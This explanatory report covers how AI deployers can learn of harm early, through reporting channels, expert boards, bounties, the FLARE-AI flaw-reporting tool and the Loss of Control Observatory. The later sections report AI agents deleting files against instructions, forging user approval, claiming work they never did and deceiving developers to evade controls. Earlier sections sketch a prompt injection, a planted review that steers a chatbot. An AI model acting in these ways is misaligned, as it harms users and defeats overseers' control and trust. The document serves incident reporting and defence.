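# How AI Deployers Can Find Harm Early: Reporting Channels, Paid Expert Boards, and Rewards for Reporting Flaws

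## How a company that deploys AI can learn of harm early

An AI deployer is an organisation that offers an AI system to people or uses one with them, such as a bank with an automated loan adviser or a city that answers residents' questions through a chatbot. Many deployers license the model from a developer, the company that trained it, and add their own instructions, data and web page. Some companies are both developer and deployer, such as OpenAI, which trains models and runs ChatGPT.

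When an AI system harms someone, the company that deployed it may hear of the harm late or not at all. Three mechanisms can help. The first is a harm-reporting channel, which is any way for people outside the responsible team to tell the company that the system has caused harm or may do so. The second is paying outside experts to review the company's decisions. They can sit on an oversight board, which works under written rules and makes rulings that may or may not bind the company, or on an advisory council, whose advice the company is free to reject. The third is rewards for reporting problems. Companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and public authorities pay insiders for disclosing what an employer has hidden.

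### Why deployers miss harm

Before release, companies run standard evaluations and have testers attack the system as a hostile user would (red-teaming). But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that these tests cover failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, and that real use brings others. For example, some chatbot users reported harm to their mental and physical health. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University connects this with very long conversations, which developers had not planned for and which wear down a model's safety training. Carmakers met the same problem long ago, and they have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of a car, even abuse that the contract forbids.

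A deployer is often in a worse position than the developer to find harm, because it puts a general model into a setting the developer may never have considered. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the situation where developers and deployers are least able to find all the critical flaws themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies would let some serious harm through, and for that reason supports adverse event reporting, the kind of system doctors use to report the side effects of drugs.

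Users meet the remaining failures first. Automated monitors catch some of them, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers all human reporters, not only users, and comes from cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to how much a shop's chatbot monitor would miss. Some harm leaves no trace that a monitor could detect, as when a customer ends a polite conversation and then follows the chatbot's bad advice at home.

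Several organisations may also each hold some of the facts about one case. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied how nine safety-critical American industries collect reports. Their best figures are on aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) systems capture an estimated 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone filed 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that someone else had also filed. Similarly, when a chatbot is involved in harm, the deployer has the conversation, the developer has the model, and a hospital may be treating the person harmed.

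Sometimes the company already has the information and does nothing with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued in 2006 that the routines that make a firm efficient also filter out information about risk. For example, a support agent might file a complaint about dangerous advice under "product question" because the form has no other box, and no manager would see it. Bamberger was writing about regulated firms in general, so his argument gives a reason to expect this problem at AI deployers but doesn't show how common it is.

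### The basic terms

Suppose a home-goods retailer runs its support chatbot on a licensed model and has a policy that the chatbot must never contradict a product's safety label. A customer asks how to get a stain out of a bath, and the chatbot recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which gives off a toxic gas.

The flaw is whatever makes that answer possible, such as the chatbot writing cleaning advice without checking labels. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. By that definition, the flaw exists from launch, even if nobody has asked about cleaning a bath.

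A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. For example, if the chatbot also reads customer reviews, a prankster could plant a sentence in a review that the chatbot will repeat as advice.

A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident. In this example, the hazard is the flawed chatbot running on the site of a shop that sells both bottles to people who are about to clean something. An incident is a real event in which the system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. Here, the customer mixes the two, breathes the gas and goes to hospital. In a near miss, the customer opens both bottles but reads the label and stops before mixing them.

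Sources define "incident" differently, so their counts are hard to compare. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes keeping "incident" for actual harm and using "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would make the case of the customer with the open bottles a hazard. Wei and Heim count near misses as a type of incident. The definition in *FLARE-AI* includes policy violations, so the chatbot's answer about the bath is arguably an incident regardless of what the customer does next. For finding harm early, the useful distinction is whether anybody came to harm.

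### The path of a report

Between the dangerous answer and a safer chatbot there are six steps: discovery, report, triage, decision, fix and disclosure.

Somebody has to notice that an AI's answer is dangerous and tell the company, but often there is nowhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no disclosure channel.

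The company must then triage the reports, which means sorting them by validity and urgency and sending each to someone who can act on it. To do this, the developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted want to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, since laws differ. An angry customer probably won't supply these details, but a retailer can recover most of them from its own logs if the complaint includes a time and an account name.

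Then someone with authority decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether the chatbot stays online in the meantime. The fix may be quick if the retailer only needs to block a topic or change its instructions. Retraining the model is up to the developer, and until that happens other shops that use the same model may be giving the same advice. This is why disclosure matters. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies privately and publishes after they have had time to fix the flaw. (FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to several of them at once.)

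A harm-reporting channel works at the reporting step, for people who have already found a harm, usually by accident. A bug bounty works earlier, because it pays people to look for flaws that no customer has hit yet. An outside board works at the decision step, where it takes some of the judgement away from people who may want to keep the product online. If it publishes its rulings, it also contributes to disclosure. A whistleblower award is for cases where the company's internal process has failed, and an employee who has watched managers shelve a report takes the matter to a public authority. None of these mechanisms fixes a chatbot, and a company that adds channels without adding people to triage reports mostly ends up with more reports waiting for review.

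### Bounties and whistleblower awards

People use "whistleblower reward" for two payments that have little in common.

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. For example, a researcher might earn a bounty by showing that a planted review can steer the retailer's chatbot. The company sets the scope, judges the reports and pays from its own budget. Researchers also look for a safe harbour, which is the company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and within its rules.

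A whistleblower is someone who uses inside knowledge, usually from a job, to report wrongdoing or danger. A whistleblower award usually comes from a public authority, as a share of the penalty it collects. Suppose a manager at the retailer has read forty complaints about the bath advice, keeps the chatbot running through the holiday season, and assures investors that there have been no safety complaints. An employee who takes the emails to a regulator might qualify for an award if the manager broke a law and the regulator collects a penalty. This kind of award pays nothing for reporting a flaw that leads to no penalty, even if the flaw is dangerous.

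A bounty can therefore help a company discover what it does not know, but it is a poor way to expose what managers know and have kept quiet, because the people who would judge the claim work for the accused company. An award can expose concealment, but it cannot reveal what nobody inside the company knows. Neither scheme fits the customer in hospital, who reports because she was hurt and receives no payment through the usual harm-reporting channel.

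### Acting early when reports come late

These mechanisms can be called proactive, even though most user reports follow some first harm, partly because the same harm can recur. A chatbot that gives one customer dangerous advice will probably give it to the next customer who asks, so a company that acts on the first report protects everyone who would have asked later. Wei and Heim use the term "safety learning" for this aim of using past incidents to prevent future harm.

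Reports of near misses also allow a company to learn before anyone has come to harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses as part of detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A customer who avoided harm, for example by reading a label in time, has little reason to write in, so a company that wants these reports has to ask for them.

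Fear of punishment also discourages reporting. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems seldom serve both learning and accountability, because the two require opposite designs. People responsible for a mistake will not volunteer the facts if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group such as pilots, dispatchers or flight attendants.

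### Legal duties to report incidents

Few laws require an ordinary deployer to report anything of this kind. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries resulting from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (its trained parameters); harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. From 1 January 2027 it will require large frontier developers, those with more than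 $500 million in annual revenue, to report within 72 hours. A retailer that licenses a model falls outside both laws. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, the companies that put those systems on the market. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, but need not report near misses. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in June 2026, would also apply to frontier developers. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), they would have seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The US still had no general federal duty of this sort in September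 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella's Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Older rules on data breaches and on cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors do cover ordinary companies, but bad advice about a bath would trigger neither. China comes closest to imposing a duty on deployers. Wei and Heim describe an August 2023 regulation that requires AI service providers to give users a channel for reporting problems.

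### What experts expected in 2024

Before most of these laws existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large models could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

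| Measure | Agreement, lowest to highest across the four risks | Share of experts who put it in their ten |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% | 55% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | 64% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 54% |
| Bug bounties | about 41–64% | 32% |

The range for bounties combines the experts who agreed strongly with those who agreed somewhat. Agreement was lowest for democratic processes and highest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. This is perhaps to be expected, since a researcher can demonstrate in a single conversation that a model gives out weapons advice, but not that it is slowly damaging an election.

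These are opinions about measures that mostly had no track record with AI. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, and the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, which makes all the measures look better. The list also matches the three mechanisms only loosely. It included audits before release instead of a standing board, and protection for whistleblowers but not payment.

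## FLARE-AI: one report sent to every affected company

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free website where anyone can describe a problem with an AI system once and send the report to several organisations. No AI company owns it. Its designers built it because many flaws are transferable, meaning that a flaw in one system often appears in others with similar training data or design. For example, a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safety training may also work on several others. If the researcher who finds it tells only one company, the others probably won't learn of it, since companies have little reason to pass reports to competitors.

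### From the 2025 proposal to the website

The project began at a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 33 co-authors published the resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard AI Flaw Report with the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it breaks. For bad outputs, they would also report how often the output appears, since a chatbot can give a dangerous answer once and a safe one the next ten times. Companies would promise researchers a safe harbour and pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security ones. A new Disclosure Coordination Center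 would receive the reports, pass them to every affected developer, app maker, hosting service and government agency, and decide how long a sensitive flaw stays private.

In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Longpre described two common outcomes when someone finds a flaw in an AI system. Either they email the developer and the flaw disappears from view, or they post it on social media to shame the company.

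Longpre and colleagues had a prototype form online by August 2025, released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, and presented it at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The website does part of the Center's job by preparing reports and passing them on, but the recipients still have to check them and agree on when to publish.

### Twelve forms that do not fit together

To design the tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems.

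| System | What it accepts | Fields in all (required) | Anonymous reports | Shares with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 (4) | No | Yes | Yes |
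| OpenAI's Report Content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon's centre for coordinated disclosure | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes | No |
| ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE | Incidents in any system | 53 (15) | No | Yes | No |
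| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | All kinds, any system | 10 (9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards, any system | 13–19 (6) | No | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | All kinds, any system | 19 (7) | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies | All kinds, any system | 10 (9) | No | No | Yes |
| OECD reporting framework | All kinds, any system | 29 (7) | No | Yes | Yes |

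The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The OECD entry is a framework that a few governments, such as the Netherlands, use internally, and the public cannot file reports through it. Three of the 12 allow anonymity, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine offer a way to make a report public. Only Anthropic's and CERT/CC's forms offer all three. People who find security flaws seem to get better terms than people who have been harmed. OpenAI's form for security researchers offers two of the three options, while Report Content, its form for ordinary users, offers none.

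Longpre and colleagues identified five problems from the comparison and their talks with researchers. One is that people cannot find the forms. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and even more had not heard of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. People who find a form often cannot tell whether it covers their problem. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its bounty programme accepts only three, and content violations go through separate channels.

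The forms also collect different facts and omit some important ones. Recipients told the team that they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about this. The team also found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, and the organisations that do share them have no common machine-readable format.

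The fifth problem is that a report can contain illegal material. Possessing or sending child sexual abuse material can be a crime whatever the person's intentions, so a user who attaches such an image to prove that a model produced it may be breaking the law. According to the comparison, only AIID among the 12 systems gives guidance on this.

### Short forms and detailed reports

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The others came from incident databases, coordination bodies, bounty platforms, and safety and policy groups. Security researchers tested the prototype by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

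Researchers who file reports warned that a long list of required fields would put people off, while developers who receive reports wanted enough detail for triage, including a way to identify the exact session. Without such details, a report may be impossible to reproduce. The team settled on a few required fields and a larger set of optional ones, and the site hides questions that earlier answers make irrelevant.

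The experts' comments also led to smaller changes. The label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the reporter were admitting to something. The single severity scale became two, one for individuals and one for society, because a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one user but a good deal across millions. Contact details became optional, and people who did not know which model they had used could select "unknown".

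Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly consulted North American and European organisations. The organisations they list also include no bank, retailer or hospital that mainly runs AI on someone else's model. This omission becomes apparent when a customer of such a company tries to use the form.

### One report, step by step

In the earlier example, a customer mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner on the advice of a home-goods retailer's chatbot and ended up in hospital. Suppose her brother has a screenshot of the conversation and decides to report it through FLARE-AI.

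The form has eight steps, and the first consists of three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the problem involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, and the brother answers no. If he had answered yes, the site would have blocked the normal report and directed him to authorities that can handle such material.

The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Together they produce four types of report, which the retailer's chatbot can illustrate:

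| | Bad actor could use the flaw | No bad actor involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has happened** | Security incident: a prankster plants advice in a product review, the chatbot repeats it and a customer is hurt | Real-world incident: the chatbot recommends the mixture on its own and a customer is hurt |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability: a researcher shows that a planted review can steer the chatbot | Hazard: a customer gets the advice but reads the label in time |

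The brother answers yes to harm and no to bad intent, so he is reporting a real-world incident. The question on intent is harder than it looks, because somebody who wanted to make a toxic gas could also ask the chatbot about cleaning products. A cautious person might therefore answer yes and then face questions about attackers.

In the second step he enters the affected system and, if he wants to, his contact details. He knows the shop's name but not which company's model is behind the chatbot, so he picks "unknown".

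Next, he describes what happened and classifies the harm. The categories come from AIAAIC, and choosing a broad one brings up narrower ones. He rates the severity separately for his sister and for society. He can add the session number, the steps to reproduce the answer, the screenshot with a caption, and whether he plans to go public. For a known system, the site would also link to the policies the answer might break.

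Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. (An appendix to the paper gives the number as six to eight.) Optional fields bring the total to 30.

The last step produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels every answer so that a recipient's software can sort reports by severity or product without anyone retyping them. The "LD" stands for linked data, which lets the file connect a model's name to its version and maker. Longpre and colleagues also describe converters that rewrite the file for CERT/CC, CISA and AVID.

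The brother can just download the file, and the site then keeps no copy. Or he can choose recipients from a list on which the site has already ticked the likely ones. The site ticks a model's developer when the report names that specific model, but he could not name one. The list consists of AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators, so the retailer may not be on it. His report would probably go to the incident databases, and he would have to email the file to the retailer himself.

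Sending the report to the incident databases would be useful, but slow. AIID, AIAAIC and AVID take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. Wei and Heim consider the databases good first steps, but say they often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents and have little support from industry or government. Most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society. AIID also collects incidents that have appeared in the news, so the sister's case might not be added until a journalist covers it.

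A researcher who reported the planted-review attack on the same chatbot would have a better route, so the retailer could well hear of that attack, which nobody has carried out, before it hears of the woman in hospital. Carnegie Mellon University describes a link from FLARE-AI to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosure. Specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build a model into their own products). They can also give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

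### FLARE-AI among other reporting systems

Wei and Heim describe incident reporting systems in terms of seven design choices. Designers must choose the goal (learning or accountability), who reports to whom, whether the system covers safety, security or rights, and how close to harm an event must come before it counts. They also decide whether reporting is voluntary, who may know the reporter's name, and what happens after a report.

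FLARE-AI is voluntary. The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies do report when the law requires it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the main US database on drugs and medical devices come from manufacturers who are legally required to file them. Another study found that laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But mandates generally cover severe harm, and most incidents are not severe. In a hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody. A voluntary system can collect reports of such harmless incidents, and of hazards that no customer has encountered yet.

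It is unclear whether people will use a voluntary system. The usual model is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes names, and the aviation regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the design, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. As with both of these systems, no regulator runs FLARE-AI. But it cannot offer the legal protection that made the aviation system attractive, and competition gives AI companies more reason than airlines to keep quiet.

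FLARE-AI lets reporters choose whether to remain anonymous. Fear of being identified is a main reason people stay silent, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. However, nobody can go back to an anonymous reporter with questions. The brother has little to lose by being identified and would do well to leave an email address, though an employee of the retailer would have more to lose.

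FLARE-AI accepts reports of safety, security and rights problems through a single channel, which few older systems do. One precedent is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and forwards each to the right agency. Combining safety and security reports makes it harder to decide what to share. Telling a dozen organisations about bad cleaning advice can only help, but if they are all told how to hijack a chatbot, the method could leak from any of them before anyone has fixed the flaw. Longpre and colleagues propose giving developers the full technical details and databases only the public part of the report.

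Wei and Heim list information sharing, public disclosure, audits and regulatory action as the steps that follow a report, and FLARE-AI handles the information sharing. In industries with long experience, a report leads to an investigation, then to changes, and then to checks on whether they worked. AI companies and researchers have not yet agreed on how to investigate an incident, so even a well-written report can reach a company that has no procedure for investigating it.

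### The state of the system since July 2026

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo and said that they were working with recipients to bring delivery fully online. For any other recipient on the list, the person reporting got a file and a note of where to send it. It is unclear whether delivery or use has grown since then. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reported in September that CISA, a CERT/CC partner, was moving to a new platform, VINCE-NT. It is uncertain how this affects FLARE-AI's link to VINCE.

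FLARE-AI's design includes status updates for the reporter, but companies do not have to respond, and they face no consequence from FLARE-AI if they ignore a report. Filing a report there also does not satisfy a legal duty, because the tool does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

No study has tested whether FLARE-AI makes companies fix flaws faster, either. Longpre and colleagues leave that question, along with any effect on the number of reports, to future research. Their evidence so far comes from prototype sessions, where testers found confusing labels and missing options. The sessions helped the team improve the form, but they provide little evidence about what happens after someone submits a report. Longpre and colleagues also cite research on ordinary software in which outside disclosure made companies release fixes sooner. I would expect some of that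 effect to carry over if AI flaws were more like software flaws, but a software hole is usually either open or closed, while a chatbot may give bad advice one time in fifty and still do so after a repair.

In Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury raised two other difficulties. Schemes like this can be flooded with reports, many of them trivial, and they need an authoritative organisation behind them. A bill in Congress might supply that authority. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act on 18 June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. It would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a national database of AI flaws. The definition of a flaw in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature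 of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) follows FLARE-AI's almost word for word, and adds that a flaw need not involve malice or actual harm. Reporting would stay voluntary, and the bill would not require companies to act on the reports.

Other organisations are building their own central reporting points. Antipov (2026), in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*, reported in August that the Linux Foundation had launched SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses. The US government has Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating work on vulnerabilities. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts think the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. American cybersecurity already has overlapping systems. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies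 with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Unless the new AI platforms accept one another's files, researchers will again have to fill in several forms.

### What a deployer would need

Most customers will never visit FLARE-AI. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. A retailer therefore needs its own channel first, ideally a link inside the chat window that attaches the conversation automatically. Since FLARE-AI's code is open, the retailer could adapt the form for its own site, fill in the model's name and version itself, and send the finished file to the developer.

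Outsiders also need to know where to send reports. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, from an open project, offers tools for writing a disclosure policy and a security.txt file, a short text file on a website that lists whom to contact about security. It also offers safe-harbour wording that lawyers have reviewed. But a policy limited to security would miss many problems. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and places most of the problems it assesses in the second group. The bath advice is also a behavioural flaw, so the retailer's policy should say that it welcomes reports of such flaws.

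A small company can receive the file by email, and a larger one could connect its complaint software to FLARE-AI directly once that service is running. Finding the conversation is harder. The retailer has to keep logs of the chat, the model version, the chatbot's instructions and any reviews or product pages it drew on, for long enough to match them to a complaint made weeks later. Staff also need written instructions for handling illegal images, so that nobody forwards one to a colleague for a second opinion.

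Someone must also read the inbox every day and have permission to block a topic or take the chatbot offline without waiting for a meeting. For flaws in the model itself, the retailer needs a named contact at the developer and a contract that allows it to pass on customers' conversations, with personal details removed where possible. It should arrange both before launch, because a retailer that starts looking for the developer's reporting address only after a customer has gone to hospital will run into the scattered forms that Longpre and colleagues found.

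## Social media posts and hotlines as sources of harm reports

Many people who catch an AI system misbehaving post a screenshot instead of looking for a reporting form. Some of these posts get results, as in 2025, when word spread on X that a coding agent had wiped a company's database and the attention forced the agent's maker to update it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, cite that case as a reason to search X for others. In five months of posts, they found 183,420 that looked like reports of an AI system deceiving someone or acting against its user's wishes. Posts can also appear minutes after an event, while an incident database may take weeks or months to add it.

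A company can set up a dedicated social media account or hashtag and ask people to report failures there. People who use it expect the company to read their posts, so staff can write back and ask what happened next, but customers have to know that it exists. The company can also search for posts that nobody addressed to it. This finds posts by people who have never heard of the account or hashtag, or who are too angry to use it, but it also brings in jokes, advertising and rumours.

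The Loss of Control Observatory relies on searching for reports of harm. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developer, deployer or user did not intend. A screenshot rarely proves both concealment and a misaligned goal, so the count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, where the AI system either acts against someone's intentions or conceals something. Typical cases are coding agents that delete files they were told to leave alone, agents that forge their user's approval, and assistants that report work they never did.

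The search uses more than 1,000 keywords. A post must mention AI and contain either a term that suggests scheming, such as "without permission", or a sign of alarm, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. It must also include an image or a link to a shared chat. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider shared chats more reliable evidence because users cannot doctor them, but screenshots can show agents working outside a chat window.

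A cheap language model then screens the posts and is told to keep anything borderline. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the remaining posts and their images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Jokes, deliberate misuse and clear cases of ordinary error get 0 or 1. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that is more likely to show scheming-related behaviour than to have a mundane explanation, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The researchers keep posts that score at least 5, except those that describe experiments.

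Next, software groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording overlaps somewhat. The largest group had 112 posts about one agent that deleted a user's emails. A final review corrects the groups of three or more posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual but list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it, so it is unclear how much a person did.

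| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search of X, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by the cheap model | 183,420 posts |
| Score of at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts as an incident. Only one scored 8 (an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code), and none scored 9.

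To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts themselves. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus, the best result among nine models.

That is good agreement, but a test on 52 selected posts cannot detect rare errors. Those errors matter here because the model accepts so few posts. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 500 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 367 false reports, compared with only 895 posts accepted.

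### What a rising count can mean

The Observatory published its summer figures on 28 August, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reproduces them. The table shows them alongside those for the first and last months of the original study.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
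| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The running total stood at 1,664 on 9 August, though it is unclear whether that includes the incidents from 2025.

The count of AI loss of control incidents nearly doubled in July, and press reports such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) led with that increase. Most of it was a return to the level of early spring after a quiet June. The previous peak was 10.5 incidents a day, in March, and the 30 days to 7 August passed it by about 8%.

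Growth in the number of people using AI and complaining about it probably explains some of the longer rise, from 2 incidents a day to 10, but it can't explain all of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. Their regression puts growth in incidents at about 47% a month. When they control for both kinds of post, their coefficient implies roughly 27% a month.

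Neither comparison measures how many people used AI agents or how much work they gave them. Several companies released more capable agents during the study, and an agent with access to files can delete them, which a chatbot cannot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that heavier use of agents could explain the rise. To estimate how often a model schemes, they would also need to know how many times it could have schemed but did not, and only the AI companies have this data. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the researchers want AI companies to be legally required to monitor and report serious incidents.

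Press attention is harder to rule out. Merging duplicates stops a famous case from counting 112 times, but someone who reads about it may check their own agent's work and post what they find, which counts as a new incident. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, perhaps because agents were behaving worse or because users had learned what a convincing screenshot looks like.

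Press coverage can also add to other counts. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds its cases in news articles. In August it logged the story about July's total as a separate incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

Some duplicates also remain. In one case, the software had merged five posts about a single coding tool, and the final review split them into five incidents. But the researchers' notes describe one as a later report of a database deletion, one as a follow-up on a wiped codebase, and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The five posts seem to describe two main events, and the database deletion appears to be the one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few extra incidents barely change a total of 698, but nobody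 reviewed the groups of two posts.

Some reports may also be hoaxes, since anyone can edit a screenshot. The scoring model has instructions to score implausible claims lower and, when in doubt, to assume an ordinary error. This should catch careless fakes, but a careful one may look just like a real screenshot. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, and they suggest contacting the person who posted when a use of the data requires more certainty. They compare their reports to those in the UK's Yellow Card scheme, where patients report side effects of medicines. Nobody can confirm every Yellow Card report either, but together the reports can still point to a problem.

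The people who post are also unrepresentative. Eastern Eye reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases, so the data contain little about patients, pupils or bank customers. The software compares incidents, not authors, so one user who posts ten different failures adds ten to the count.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that the true number is almost certainly higher than theirs, because many people don't notice such behaviour, don't post about it or are bound by confidentiality rules. They are probably right. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on news stories, added 148 entries from May to July. That is less than half of the Observatory's figure for July alone, although the two count different things. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic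 were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. But an undercount can still produce a false trend. If people post 1% of failures one month and 2% the next, the count doubles even if the AI systems behave as before.

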